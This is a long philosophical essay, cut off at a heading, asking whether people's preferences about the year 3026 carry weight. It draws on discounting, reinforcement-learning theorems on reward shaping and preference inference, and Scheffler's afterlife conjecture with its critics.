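# Do people's preferences about the far future carry weight, or are they built from short-term practice?

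## What it means to have a preference about a thousand years from now

To have a preference about the far future is to rank one way the world might go, several centuries or more from now, above another. Someone who says they would rather humanity still existed in a thousand years seems to have such a preference. Philosophers appeal to these preferences when they argue about what the living owe to later generations, and economists have to decide how to treat them when they weigh the costs of climate policy. People develop preferences about food, savings or work as they act, see the results and adjust. Nobody has done this over a thousand years. It is therefore an open question whether people hold definite preferences about so distant a time, or whether they apply habits formed over hours, years and decades to a question that only sounds familiar.

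Suppose a town must store toxic waste, and its residents vote on two designs. The durable store costs each household 30 dollars a year and stays safe for 10,000 years. The cheap store costs households nothing extra and will probably start to leak after 1,000 years, around the year 3026. (Real rules for nuclear waste also cover thousands of years.) Neither store will harm anyone now alive. Most residents vote for the cheap one. They may care little about the year 3026, but we can't conclude that from the vote alone.

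### Choosing, wanting and judging

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which a person or group ranks X above Y. It is subjective because it belongs to whoever does the ranking, so "the durable store is better" and "Ruth prefers the durable store" are different claims, and either can be true without the other. It is comparative because wanting something does not settle what one would give up for it. Ruth can want both low bills and a clean river without having decided which matters more to her.

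Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, adds that the ranking must be total, meaning that it covers everything the person regards as relevant to the choice. Ruth may favour the durable store for its safety and the cheap one for its cost. Her preference is how she ranks the two after weighing safety, cost, fairness and whatever else matters to her. Hausman requires this because economists treat preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, as determining what people choose, and a ranking that left out Ruth's moral commitments could not determine her choices in this way. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects this account and argues that economists need no explicit definition of preference. That may be true for people buying cars, but it is harder to accept for preferences about the year 3026, where the ordinary signs of a preference no longer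 agree with one another.

Someone who wants a cup of tea is usually disposed to make one, is pleased by the thought of it, and judges that tea would be a good idea. *Desire* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes a disagreement among philosophers about which of these is essential to wanting. The most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes likely to bring it about. Other philosophers hold that it is to be disposed to feel pleasure when the thing seems to be so and displeasure when it seems not to be. A tradition that perhaps starts with Socrates equates wanting a thing with thinking it good. The disagreement hardly matters for tea, because the disposition, feeling and judgement normally occur together, but a person can easily have one without the others when the preference is about the year 3026.

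Ruth has only the judgement that a clean valley in 3026 is better than a poisoned one, by enough to justify 30 dollars a year. She feels nothing when she thinks about it, she votes for the cheap store, and she would do so again. Some philosophers would doubt her sincerity, because they hold that judging a thing good gives a person some motive to pursue it. Others think a person can consistently believe that something is good without having any motive to pursue it.

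Tomas has only the feeling. A picture of rusting drums in the year 3026 distresses him, but he lives in another country, has no vote, and has never asked himself whether preventing the leak would be worth the money. Defenders of the action-based theory have trouble with cases like his, and with the desire that a committee should decide in your favour whatever you do. They can call these states wishes rather than desires, or they can say that the person has a disposition to act but no occasion to use it. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued instead that creatures who could feel pleasure and displeasure but had no disposition to act would still have desires.

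Ana has only the disposition. She reliably votes for whichever option carries the lower risk of a leak, as her parents did. She feels nothing about 3026, and when asked whether a clean valley then would be better than more money now, she has no opinion. Not every regular pattern of behaviour is the kind of disposition that amounts to a preference. A woman who tends to stutter, for example, doesn't necessarily want to. One could test Ana by telling her that both stores would be equally safe in 3026. If she still votes for the durable one, her disposition never concerned 3026, and may have been a taste for solid workmanship.

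In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices, without reference to mental states. Economists call this approach revealed preference. On that definition, Ana prefers the durable store, Ruth prefers the cheap one and Tomas has no preference. Hausman objects that people plainly have preferences among outcomes they cannot choose between. A chess player cares which reply her opponent makes, though she cannot choose it, and game theory depends on such preferences. The objection is stronger for the far future. The residents can choose between two designs for a store, but they cannot choose what the valley will be like in 3026. They can only rank the possibilities and guess how each design would affect which one occurs.

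If choice is not the criterion, we can ask people what they prefer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two ways to interpret their answers, either as further behaviour or as reports by people with privileged access to their own minds. On the behavioural interpretation, a survey about the year 3026 shows how people answer such surveys. On the introspective one, it is evidence of a ranking they already hold, which presupposes that they have one. People can express an all-things-considered ranking through a choice or a judgement. Tomas's distress is one input to such a ranking, but it isn't a ranking until he weighs it against the money.

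### Stable and coherent

A preference is stable if a person gives the same answer when asked again at another time or in other words. In March, a form describes the cheap store as 10 per cent likely to fail early, and Ruth chooses the durable one. In June, the form describes the cheap store as 90 per cent likely to last, and she chooses that one instead.

Preferences are coherent if they do not contradict one another. Ruth's do, because she prefers the durable store to the cheap store, the cheap store to leaving the drums in a field, and the field to the durable store. Whichever of the three the town chooses, she would prefer one of the others.

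The standard argument that circular preferences are irrational goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey. A stamp collector prefers stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents for any exchange she prefers. She walks into a shop with A and pays to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She is now 30 cents poorer and holds the stamp she came in with, and the dealer can repeat the trades. The argument assumes that each swap remains worth some money to her no matter how many she has made, which a critic can deny.

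Preferences can also contradict one another across dates. A person might prefer one apple today to two tomorrow, but two apples in 51 days to one in 50. If she still judges delay the same way on the fiftieth day, she will then want the single apple. The town could be in the same position if it resolved to seal the store properly in fifty years, while foreseeing that it would then rather keep the money.

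Stability and coherence are independent. Someone may have the same circular preferences all their life, or hold a consistent ranking on Monday and a different, equally consistent one on Tuesday. Economists usually require little stability. Hausman's version of the assumption is that preferences stay largely unchanged over the period in which one is trying to explain or predict choices. For a car buyer, that might be a fortnight. The durable store requires more stability, because the town must stay willing to pay for it every year.

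A person may also have no ranking at all, rather than an unstable one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways in which a ranking can be incomplete. Ruth may not have thought about the matter, in which case thought or information would lead her to the one answer implicit in what she already cares about. She may be able to fill the gap in more than one way, with nothing to determine which. Or she may be unable to fill it, just as many people could not say whether they would rather lose the pyramids at Giza or the giant panda. All three can look like the same non-answer on a questionnaire, or Ruth may tick a box anyway, using a ranking she makes up on the spot.

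### Caring less because it is later, and caring less because it may not come

Discounting a future outcome means giving it less weight in a decision than the same outcome would have now. In the usual economic model, the value of a good that arrives after t years is its value today divided by (1 + r)^t, where r is the discount rate. No single rate fits the apple chooser's decisions, because taking one apple today over two tomorrow requires a daily rate above 100 per cent, while taking two on day 51 over one on day 50 requires a daily rate below 100 per cent.

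Small discount rates have large effects over a thousand years. At 1 per cent a year, a harm in 3026 counts for about 1/21,000 as much as the same harm today. At 0.1 per cent, it counts for about 37 per cent as much. What a given rate represents therefore matters a good deal. *Time discounting and time preference* (Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue, 2002) stresses throughout that time preference proper needs to be separated from the many other considerations that shape choices over time.

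Pure time preference is caring less about an outcome only because it comes later. Discounting for uncertainty is giving an outcome less weight because it may never happen. Suppose two people each give a poisoned valley in 3026 a third of the weight they would give one today. The first thinks there is only a one in three chance that anybody will be living there. The second cares less about people who live later. If both learned that the valley would certainly be inhabited, only the first would stop discounting.

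A positive discount rate can be mistaken for impatience. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* describes how Nicholas Stern's 2007 review of the economics of climate change discounted future welfare by 0.1 per cent a year. That rate stood for the yearly risk that some unrelated disaster would end the human race, and Stern accepted the ethical case for having no pure time preference. His rate for goods was 1.4 per cent. The other 1.3 points came from the assumption that people will grow richer, so that an extra dollar will do less for them than it does for people now. Economists who favoured slower action on the climate tended to use rates of 4 to 6 per cent.

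Whether anyone ought to have a pure time preference is a separate dispute. The main argument against it is that welfare should be valued impartially, so curing a headache is worth the same in any year. Defenders such as the economist Kenneth Arrow reply that people may morally favour those close to them, and that strict impartiality would be too demanding. Arrow calculated that under plausible conditions it would oblige the present generation to save more than two thirds of its income. Greaves reports the reply that one can count later welfare as fully valuable without accepting a duty to produce as much value as possible. Arrow's figure also depends on assumptions about how quickly the value of extra income declines, and some economists would rather revise those assumptions than discount the welfare of later people.

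Uncertainty alone can limit spending on the far future, even among people who care a great deal about it. *The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents a model in which people discount the future only because they, or humanity, might die. For a family line that stays the same size, with births replacing deaths, the weight on welfare t years ahead is (1 − M)^t, where M is the yearly risk of human extinction. A higher M makes investment for later less attractive, even though people care just as much about their descendants. The formula assumes that M is constant, so it suits the waste store, which doesn't affect the odds of human survival, better than it suits spending meant to lower M. Because the model leaves out every other source of impatience, it can't be used to estimate how much of the neglect of the far future comes from uncertainty.

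A resident might vote for the cheap store for many reasons other than a lack of concern for the far future. He might expect the town to be gone by 3026, or expect later engineers to repair a leak for next to nothing. He might doubt the contractor's figure of 10,000 years, or suspect that some future council will stop paying the bill. He might be unable to spare the 30 dollars. Hausman argues that choices follow from preferences only in combination with beliefs, so we cannot infer a preference from a choice without knowing what the chooser believed. A vote for the durable store is ambiguous too, because the household may be thinking of what its house will sell for next spring. But if residents trusted the engineers, expected the valley to be full of people, could easily afford the money and still refused, it would be hard to say that they cared much.

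### Two senses of "weight"

A preference about the far future can carry weight in two senses. Its motivational weight is how much it moves the person who holds it to act when acting requires a sacrifice. Its normative weight is how much reason it gives anyone to bring about what that person prefers.

Philosophers commonly count one desire as stronger than another if a person would act on it when she could satisfy either but not both, other things being equal. This is only a rough guide. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone who wants a child to do well may be readier to act when he is wide awake than when he is sleepy, and when the benefit will come now rather than in a month, without wanting the child's welfare any more or less. A preference about 3026 might likewise have little effect on what a person does, for reasons unrelated to how much he cares.

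Followers of David Hume and their opponents have long disagreed about the normative weight of preferences. Humeans hold that a person has a reason to do something only if it serves some desire of hers. Bernard Williams defended this view by arguing that a reason must be something a person could act on, and that acting requires a desire. If he is right, a resident with no desire related even indirectly to the people of 3026 has no reason to pay for their safety. Anti-Humeans answer that people have reason not to poison others, whatever they happen to want. On their view, the valley could matter enormously even if the residents' preferences about it added almost nothing to the case for protecting it.

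Much of the dispute over far-future preferences comes from treating the two senses as one. One person observes that the residents will not pay 30 dollars a year, and concludes that the year 3026 deserves little protection. Another starts from how bad it would be to poison a valley, and concludes that the residents must care about it deep down, however they voted. Both conclusions need a further premise. Greaves discusses an argument that includes one. It holds that a government should act on the preferences of its present citizens, and that because those citizens discount the future, the government should too. The remaining question is whether governments should defer to the living on a matter that chiefly affects people who are not yet born. Greaves notes, about a different ingredient of the discount rate, that it does not immediately follow from people's use of a certain value that they,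 or anyone else, should use it, and the same applies here.

Three views of people's preferences about the far future disagree about both kinds of weight. On the practice view, these preferences are mostly extensions of short-term practice and carry little weight of their own. On the direct-concern view, people already care about the far future, either because they are attached to humanity's continuation or because they hold general principles that apply at any date. On the reflection view, these preferences are not yet settled, but good reflection can settle them.

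## The case that far-future preferences are built from short-term practice

A resident voting on the waste store has never stored anything for a thousand years and then found out whether she was glad of it. On the practice view this is a serious gap, because people come to have definite preferences by acting and finding out. No single author sets out the whole view. Its parts come from the American philosopher John Dewey, from the theory of learning, and from mathematical work on inferring what an agent values. The argument below is a reconstruction from those parts, and none of these writers defends all of it:

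1. A preference that guides conduct forms through cycles of acting, meeting the result and adjusting.
2. Nobody completes a thousand-year cycle.
3. Beyond the horizon that people have practised, one can extend their past practice in many incompatible ways.
4. A preference that practice leaves open in this way carries little weight.

The residents may be sincere in what they say about the year 3026 and still have nothing definite in mind. The argument therefore doesn't depend on the stronger claim, which some people make, that talk about the far future is mostly for show.

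### Learning what to want

Dewey thought of a value judgement as a kind of tool for redirecting what we are doing when habit fails. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dewey's Moral Philosophy*, the test is whether acting on the judgement solves the problem with acceptable side effects, and whether living by it turns out better than living by the alternatives. For example, a couple who think they would rather live in the country can move there, miss their friends and change their minds. Dewey wrote that change is meaningless unless we connect it with "the return wave of consequences which flow from it" (quoted in the encyclopedia's *Notes to John Dewey*).

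Dewey was also suspicious of remote ends. In *Human Nature and Conduct* (1922), he criticised moralists who treat present activity as a mere means to some fixed result outside it. He also described deliberation as a way of sorting out trouble in what one is already doing, not a calculation of where the greatest advantage lies. But he called foresight indispensable, and his account is mainly about how people test and improve their value judgements. The practice argument depends on the stronger claim that practice produces the preferences in the first place. Its defenders can turn to theories of learning to support that claim.

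*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, summarises one such theory, by Quintin Pope and Alex Turner. On this theory, when a friend smiles, a person's reward system responds, and her brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit or tell a joke, so that they influence her more readily next time. Learning theorists call this step credit assignment, because it determines which earlier thoughts or actions get credit for a result. Pope and Turner think that human values accumulate from many such events. *Shard Theory: Is It True for Humans?* repeats their example of a baby who enjoys juice and learns to grab the pouch, then to move around looking for it, then to keep track of where it might be. Pope and Turner reject the idea that genes hard-code a complicated set of drives. If genes do fix some human preferences,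 the first premise fails for those, but genes can hardly have supplied a ranking of waste stores.

Psychologists studied this kind of learning in rats long before anyone applied it to human values, and economists have looked for it in experiments where people trade the same goods repeatedly. Computer scientists have a precise version, called reinforcement learning. A learner moves through a series of states and sometimes receives a reward. For each state s it keeps an estimate, V(s), of how much reward will follow from there. After every step it moves that estimate part of the way toward

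r + γV(next state)

where r is the reward it has just received and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

Suppose the juice is worth 10, γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at zero, and each correction moves an estimate halfway to its target. The first time the baby sees the pouch, picks it up and drinks, its estimate for holding the pouch rises from 0 to 5. Its estimate for seeing the pouch doesn't change, because holding the pouch was still valued at zero when the baby picked it up. The second time, seeing the pouch gains value because it leads to holding the pouch, which is now valued at 5. The target is 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the estimate for seeing the pouch rises from 0 to 2.25.

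With enough repetition, the estimates settle. According to Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), they should settle on the expected value of R1 + γR2 + γ²R3 + …, where R1 is the next reward, R2 is the one after it, and so on. A reward n steps after the next one is therefore multiplied by γⁿ.

### A thousand-year cycle

If each step is a year and γ is 0.95, a result ten years away counts for about 60 per cent of what it would count for now. At fifty years it counts for 8 per cent, and at a hundred for 0.6 per cent. The weights on all future years add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 20, so a steady yearly benefit that lasts forever is worth only as much as twenty years of it at full weight. Learning theorists call this sum the effective horizon. At 1,000 years the weight is about 5 × 10^-23, so a harm to eight billion people in the year 3026 would count for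 less than a trillionth of the same harm to one person today.

These dramatic numbers depend on a value of γ chosen only as an illustration. With γ at 0.999, which is about equivalent to Stern's rate of 0.1 per cent a year, the effective horizon is 1,000 years. Someone who cares about 3026 as much as about next year has a γ of 1, which is mathematically possible. The calculation shows what follows if people discount steeply, but whether they do is in dispute.

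The better argument for the practice view is that feedback from the far future takes too long to correct our estimates, whatever γ is. In the juice example, each time the baby went through the sequence, the reward affected the estimate for one earlier state. With a thousand yearly steps, it would take a thousand runs, or a million years, for the reward to affect the estimate for the first step. Faster methods can update that estimate after a single run, but the run still takes a thousand years. A resident who makes an estimate in 2026 therefore can't use the outcome to correct it until 3026.

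Credit assignment also gets harder. If the store leaks in 3026, the cause might be the design the town chose, a careless contractor, or a council that stopped the inspections in 2400. A baby can work out which movement brings the juice by trying again and changing one thing, but the town gets only one attempt, and the people who voted won't be alive to learn from it.

One objection is that the learner never has to wait for the end of the sequence, because the learning rule uses the estimate for the next state as a stand-in for everything that will follow. States also recur, so a farmer who has learned what fertile soil is worth doesn't need to visit 3026 to learn that it will be useful then too. The farmer can learn in this way how valuable the soil will be to whoever is farming it, but not how much that person's harvest matters to anyone alive now. Experience of one's own harvests has never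 required that judgment.

Yet people act on plans whose results come too late to teach them much. A woman of 25 starts paying into a pension that she will draw at 67. She won't get a second try, and by the time she finds out whether she saved enough, 42 years of other decisions will have affected the result. One explanation is that she has a general ability to plan that grew out of simpler habits, such as the baby's search for juice. Another is that long-term planning is a collection of separate routines that people learn from one another. On this view, she pays in because her parents did, because her employer's form had a box for it, and because she thinks of herself as sensible. Groups with useful routines did well and others copied them, so the routines look like the work of a far-sighted planner even though nobody planned them.

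This second explanation draws on established research. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli, 2025) describes two lines of work on how people acquire values, one on psychological mechanisms such as conditioned reinforcement and social learning, the other on the role of culture. The claim that long-term planning is nothing more than learned routines goes well beyond this research, and its supporters rely heavily on introspection about what prompts them when they seem to be planning. The claim is also hard to reconcile with cases where people work out a plan nobody has taught them, such as an engineer designing a bridge for a load that no bridge has carried. But if it is even roughly right, a resident's opinion about the year 3026 might be another routine, a repetition of what they have learned responsible people say about nuclear waste.

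Such routines also complicate the premise that nobody completes a thousand-year cycle, because a custom can outlive everyone who follows it. If villages that terraced their hillsides survived and their neighbours starved, terracing may have lasted because of results that took centuries to appear. But that feedback would have worked by removing villages, so no villager could have learned from it what she wanted for people centuries later.

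### Two farmers

A grandmother who wants her family to do well may want her grandchildren to be healthy, speak her language, keep the farm and remember her. She rarely has to choose between these wishes, because the same help tends to serve all of them. By 3026, the things she wants will very probably no longer occur together. The people in her valley may be healthy and happy but speak another language, have no farms and be unrelated to her. Whether she would consider that a good outcome depends on which wish matters most to her, and decades of looking after grandchildren may never have required her to decide.

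The same thing can happen with a single activity. Maren and Josef farm neighbouring fields, each starting with 300 millimetres of topsoil. Every year they can farm carefully, which keeps the soil as it is, or crop hard, which permanently washes away one millimetre. Money plays no part in the choice. Josef cares only about how deep the soil will be in the year 3026. Maren cares only about the next few harvests. Thinner soil would hurt those harvests, so she counts each millimetre lost this year as a loss of 1. Both farm carefully every year of their lives, so their neighbours can't tell from their farming that they care about different things.

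Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved a theorem that explains how such different concerns can lead to the same conduct. Suppose every state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, and each move from s to s′ adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the agent's reward, where γ is the discount factor. The best policy, meaning the best rule for what to do in each state, stays the same. This is because the potential added on entering a state is subtracted on leaving it, once discounting is taken into account. Over the whole journey the additions come to −Φ(start), which the agent's choices can't change.

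In Josef's case, let the potential be the depth of the soil and let γ be 1. He begins with a single reward in 3026, equal to the remaining depth. The change replaces it with a yearly charge of 1 for each millimetre he loses. If the field loses 40 millimetres over the thousand years, the old total is 260 and the new one is −40. The difference is 300, the depth he started with, however he farms. So his concern for 3026 has turned into a series of yearly charges just like Maren's. Klassen points out that when the potential of each state equals the best total the agent could get from there, as it does in this example, all later value drops to zero, so someone who considers only this year's charge will farm as well as someone who looks a thousand years ahead.

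Other extra rewards do change which behaviour is best. Klassen describes a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. Its designers rewarded it for riding toward the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point. Ng and colleagues showed that, when we know nothing further about the environment, only rescaling all the rewards or adding a difference in potentials is sure to preserve the best policy. If we assume that people act in the best way for what they value, we can use their conduct to rule out many hypotheses about their values, but not to tell Maren from Josef.

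Watching them learn might not help either. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives these extra rewards with one that doesn't but starts with correspondingly different estimates. The two make the same updates throughout, and for a broad class of rules for choosing actions, their behaviour is indistinguishable. A farmer who gets a small satisfaction each time she rests a field could look exactly like one who was raised to expect good things from rested fields.

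A new situation can sometimes reveal differences between people that ordinary life does not. If we offer both farmers a fertiliser that improves the harvest for thirty years but ruins the soil in 2300, Maren will use it and Josef will refuse. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) makes the general point that data from several tasks can remove some of the ambiguity about what an agent values. This method works well if we can assume that both farmers pursue their aims competently. If Josef might have misread the label, his refusal is weaker evidence of what he values.

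In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) examined what happens when we can't assume that people act competently. They divide a person into a reward function, which gives how much she values each act in each situation, and a planner, which represents all the skill, bias and error that come between what she values and what she does. Their first theorem is that any conduct fits any reward function, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose a planner that produces the same conduct whatever the rewards are. Josef's careful farming therefore fits at least three odd descriptions. He may value nothing and farm carefully out of habit. He may value each act of careful farming for itself, with no interest in what follows. Or he may hate every such act and always do what he hates most.

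Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation can't help. They argue that the odd descriptions of a person are among the simplest, because they can be built from a record of the person's conduct with hardly anything added, whereas a sensible account of someone's aims and weaknesses takes much longer to write down. They present this result as semi-formal because the measure of simplicity depends on the language used. The observer therefore can't reject the odd descriptions as needlessly complicated, and needs what they call normative assumptions, which are assumptions made in advance about what people value or how they go wrong. People evidently share many such assumptions, since they often agree about who is being irrational.

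One modest assumption is that people get better at obtaining what they want when they face the same choice again. If a child tries both taps and by the tenth bath always turns the same one, we can reasonably conclude that she wanted the water it gives. This assumption would let us infer many ordinary preferences despite the theorem. It doesn't help with preferences about the year 3026, because there are no repeated attempts to observe.

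It can also be hard to tell from a choice whether someone wants a thing for itself or for what it leads to. In *Reward Learning* (2025), Van Roy notes that someone choosing between two cars may be thinking about how well each will age, so an observer can't easily separate her view of the car from what she expects of it later. He describes an experiment in which people compared short clips of a video game where the player has to climb a ladder to get a key. A program that learned from their choices climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there, because it had learned to treat the ladder as the goal. A farmer who has protected her soil all her life might likewise want the soil for its own sake or for the food. She would do the same work in either case as long as people eat what the soil grows, but her reason could make a large difference to what she would want for a valley where people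 no longer need fields.

The Gradient's *After Orthogonality* suggests that she may have neither kind of goal. It argues that rational people align their actions with practices. A practice here is an ongoing activity with its own standards, such as mathematics or friendship, in which doing well now tends to create the conditions for doing well later. (Elsewhere in the practice argument, the word means cycles of action and adjustment.) On this account, a farmer farms well because she follows the standards of good farming. Such farmers could keep a valley fertile for a thousand years even if none of them had ever ranked possible outcomes for the year 3026.

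All of this concerns what an observer can work out about Josef's preferences. Josef himself may know that he cares about 3026. The theorems don't show that there is no fact about what a person prefers. To reach that conclusion, the practice view needs its first premise. An apprentice might have worked for both farmers and learned everything she knows about soil from doing the same tasks on both fields. Someone then shows her the fertiliser. If her preferences come only from that work, and the work suited Maren's aims as well as Josef's, then nothing about her yet determines what she prefers. A philosopher who thinks preferences have other sources can accept every theorem and still deny that the apprentice's preference is undetermined.

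### From undecided to unimportant

*Humans are not agents*, a short post about inferring human preferences, considers how to act on behalf of someone who doesn't want to live past a hundred but who will want, in every year of his life, to live until the next. Extending the yearly wish implies that he should live forever, while following the long-term wish implies that he should die at a hundred. We could ask which wish he would like to prevail, but he may not have formed a view. If he is about to meet one of two philosophers, each of whom would permanently persuade him of a different answer, then whoever arranges the meeting decides what he will prefer.

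The example isn't quite what the practice argument requires, since this man already has a long-term wish, which conflicts with his short-term one. But it does show why an unsettled preference gives others so little guidance. If the apprentice could go either way about the fertiliser, an official who promises to respect her preferences about 3026 must first choose one for her, and will then be deferring to the official's own choice. That argument concerns normative weight. The preference also lacks motivational weight, because the apprentice rests the field this spring out of a habit she already had, and a preference about 3026 that doesn't yet favour either option adds no motivation.

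Still, it doesn't always follow that preferences about the far future carry little weight. A person's practice may settle some questions about 3026 and leave others open. The sensible extensions of the grandmother's wishes differ about language and farms, but none implies that the valley should be poisoned. Where all the extensions agree, we don't have to choose among them. A defender of the practice view can answer that one extension covers only people she will live to know. On that extension, it doesn't matter whether the valley is poisoned in 3026, so a clean valley isn't worth 30 dollars a year. How much of the argument survives therefore depends on whether we have to count that narrow extension as reasonable.

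### Teaching, history and arithmetic

People learn a great deal from what happens to others. Children learn that bleach is dangerous without drinking it, residents can read about mines that leaked, and a novel can make someone care about a kind of person she has never met. This is an objection to the premise that preferences form through cycles of acting and adjusting, at least if the cycles have to be one's own. Rigoli's survey of social learning and culture supports the objection, since few researchers in either field think that people acquire all their values by trial and error.

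The practice view can account for part of this. A parent who warns a child about bleach is passing on the result of an earlier cycle, and every cycle that anyone can pass on was short. Imagined cases are a weaker objection than they seem, because nothing will correct a reader who imagines the year 3026 and wrongly pictures its people as much like her neighbours.

History is harder for this argument to accommodate. We can look back at choices people made a thousand years ago, see how they turned out, and be glad or sorry about them. This counts against the premise that nobody completes a thousand-year cycle, although we complete only half of one, because we see the results of choices that other people made. We also learn more from history about means than ends. A resident who learns which ancient walls are still standing will have better beliefs about durable stores, but she won't necessarily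 care more about who will live near hers.

The reply from general rules challenges the premise that past practice extends in many incompatible ways. Nobody learns addition by practising every sum. A child who has only added small numbers already knows how to work out that 48,613,207 plus 91,540,866 is 140,154,073. A resident who has learned not to poison people may likewise have learned a general rule. That rule doesn't mention a date, so it covers the year 3026 as well as next week.

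Defenders of the practice view can point out that small sums don't determine the rule for large ones either. The philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation that agrees with addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise always gives 5. Someone who had only added smaller numbers would have given answers that fit both operations. But if this shows that the resident has no definite rule about poisoning people in 3026, it also shows that she has no definite rule for adding large numbers, which very few people will accept.

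A more modest answer is that addition can be checked. Two strangers who add the same large numbers will get the same result, and if they don't, they can find the mistake. Two equally kind residents may disagree about the waste store because one thinks it wrong to poison anybody and the other thinks it wrong only to poison people whose lives overlap with hers. Both rules fit everything either resident has done, so their past conduct can't settle the disagreement. If the first resident would find the second's restriction arbitrary as soon as she heard it, she has good reason to say that her rule covered 3026 all along. If she has to think about whether to adopt the restriction, it is much less clear that her rule did.

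## The case that people already care about the distant future

Supporters of the direct-concern view think the residents may already care about the valley in 3026, even if they have never practised for it and vote for the cheap store. Some argue from people's attachment to humanity and its projects, which gives them a reason to want somebody to be living in the valley then. Others argue from moral principles that apply at any date, which give people a reason not to poison whoever is there.

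### A world with no successors

Suppose you will live out a normal life, but an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after your death. In *The Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) predicts that most people would be dismayed and would lose interest in much of what they now do. He thinks few would shrug it off on the grounds that they would already be dead, or add up the joy and suffering the asteroid would prevent to see whether it was good news on balance. For example, a cancer researcher works toward a cure even though she knows it may be decades away and would mostly help people after her death, but she would probably stop if she knew there would soon be nobody to cure.

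Some of this dismay is about friends and family, who would die with everyone else. To set that part aside, Scheffler turns to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no one has given birth for more than 25 years. Everybody alive can still have a full lifespan, but nobody will come after them. James's characters sink into apathy, and the government opens porn shops to keep up their interest in sex. Scheffler assumes only that people in such a world would lose confidence in the value of many activities, see less reason to pursue them and become detached from them. He calls this the afterlife conjecture, using "afterlife" to mean that other people go on living after one's own death. He allows that relief from severe pain would matter as much as ever, and that friendship probably would too.

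Everyone now alive will die, but hardly anyone treats this as a catastrophe. In the infertile world people die no earlier, but no one replaces them. Scheffler concludes that, in one important respect, the existence of strangers not yet born matters more to us than our own survival, because more of what we value depends on it. We overlook this because we take humanity's continuation for granted, so we never have the reactions we would have if it were ending.

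If Scheffler is right, people can have a real concern for humanity's future without having acted on it and seen the result. They would acquire it through ordinary activities, such as research or teaching, that make sense to them only if others will carry them on. That would answer the practice view's claim that a definite preference needs its own cycles of action and adjustment. But his evidence consists of guesses about how people would react, and he admits that nobody can verify them.

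The despair might also have a more selfish explanation, since the youngest people in the infertile world would have nobody to look after them in old age. Scheffler replies that they would still despair if robots could provide the care. Or people might be upset mainly because they had expected humanity to continue. But he thinks people who had always known they were the last generation would lack confidence in their activities from the start.

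Scheffler's main claim is that our equanimity depends on humanity's survival, which doesn't mean we are strongly motivated to secure it. A resident might be desolate in the infertile world and still refuse to pay 30 dollars a year for a safer store. Scheffler does expect the motivation to appear in one choice, between dying sooner and having humanity survive, or living longer as the only human on earth. He would, without hesitation, choose to die sooner. But since the alternative is years of complete solitude, we can learn little from this choice about what people would give up for strangers, and he himself warns against reading it as hidden altruism.

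### What the comparison leaves out

Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the “Afterlife”*, argues that Scheffler's inference is a fallacy. A traveller crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. If the apples rot, she can manage on the oranges, but if the oranges rot as well, she will die. If having both fruits is worth 110 to her, only the oranges 100, and neither 0, then losing the apples first takes away 10 and losing the oranges next takes away 100. The oranges therefore look ten times as valuable. If the oranges had rotted first, the same reasoning would have made the apples look more valuable.

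The infertile world resembles the traveller's second loss. The people in it already know they will die, and now they learn that they will have no successors. Their situation may be catastrophic because they lose both, in which case it doesn't show which loss is worse. Hiller suggests it would be fairer to ask whether we would rather live on indefinitely with no successors, or die as usual and have them. He suspects that most people would choose to live on, but he considers this a question for social scientists.

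This is a good objection to the claim that we value later people more than ourselves, but the direct-concern view requires only that we value them. Oranges matter a great deal to a traveller who has no apples, and residents are in a similar position, since none of them expects to be alive in 3026. Hiller anticipates this reply. He suggests that we may care about other people partly because our own lives are so short, and that we may not value them much at a deeper level. Still, a concern that would disappear if we lived indefinitely can be real now. His suggestion does cast doubt on whether we want successors for their sake or for ours. Someone who wants them only so that her own work has a point may not mind much if their water is bad.

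The philosopher Agnes Callard raises a different worry with the economist Robin Hanson in *Future Generations*, an episode of their podcast Minds Almost Meeting. Humanity won't last forever, so there will be a last generation. If people's lives need successors to have meaning, the last generation's lives will have none. The generation before them will have worked for people whose lives are meaningless, and the problem spreads backwards until it reaches us. Callard calls this a pyramid scheme. Hiller mentions that the philosopher Mark Johnston has compared Scheffler's argument to a Ponzi scheme.

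Hanson points out that no generation has to know it is the last. Game theorists predict that cooperation will unravel when players know which round is the final one, but not when the end comes at random. This doesn't reassure Callard, who thinks ignorance of the date would only help people deceive themselves. Hanson's better answer is that people may want humanity to reach some threshold after which it will have lasted long enough. On this account, the people in the infertile world despair because humanity has not reached the threshold and now never will. Wanting to reach it is a coherent aim, even though there will be a last generation some day.

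Callard also assumes that a generation gets none of its meaning from its own life. In the same conversation, Hanson imagines people who put 90 per cent of their weight on helping one another and 10 per cent on themselves. If we apply this split to generations, each generation's score is 10 per cent of the value of its own life plus 90 per cent of the next generation's score. If each generation's own life is worth 100, the last generation scores 10, the one before it scores 10 + 9 = 19, and the scores of earlier generations rise toward 100. The scores all fall to zero only if people put no weight on their own lives. Hanson considers that too extreme, and expects that a real last generation would be sad but would take its remaining time seriously.

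### A hundred years or a thousand

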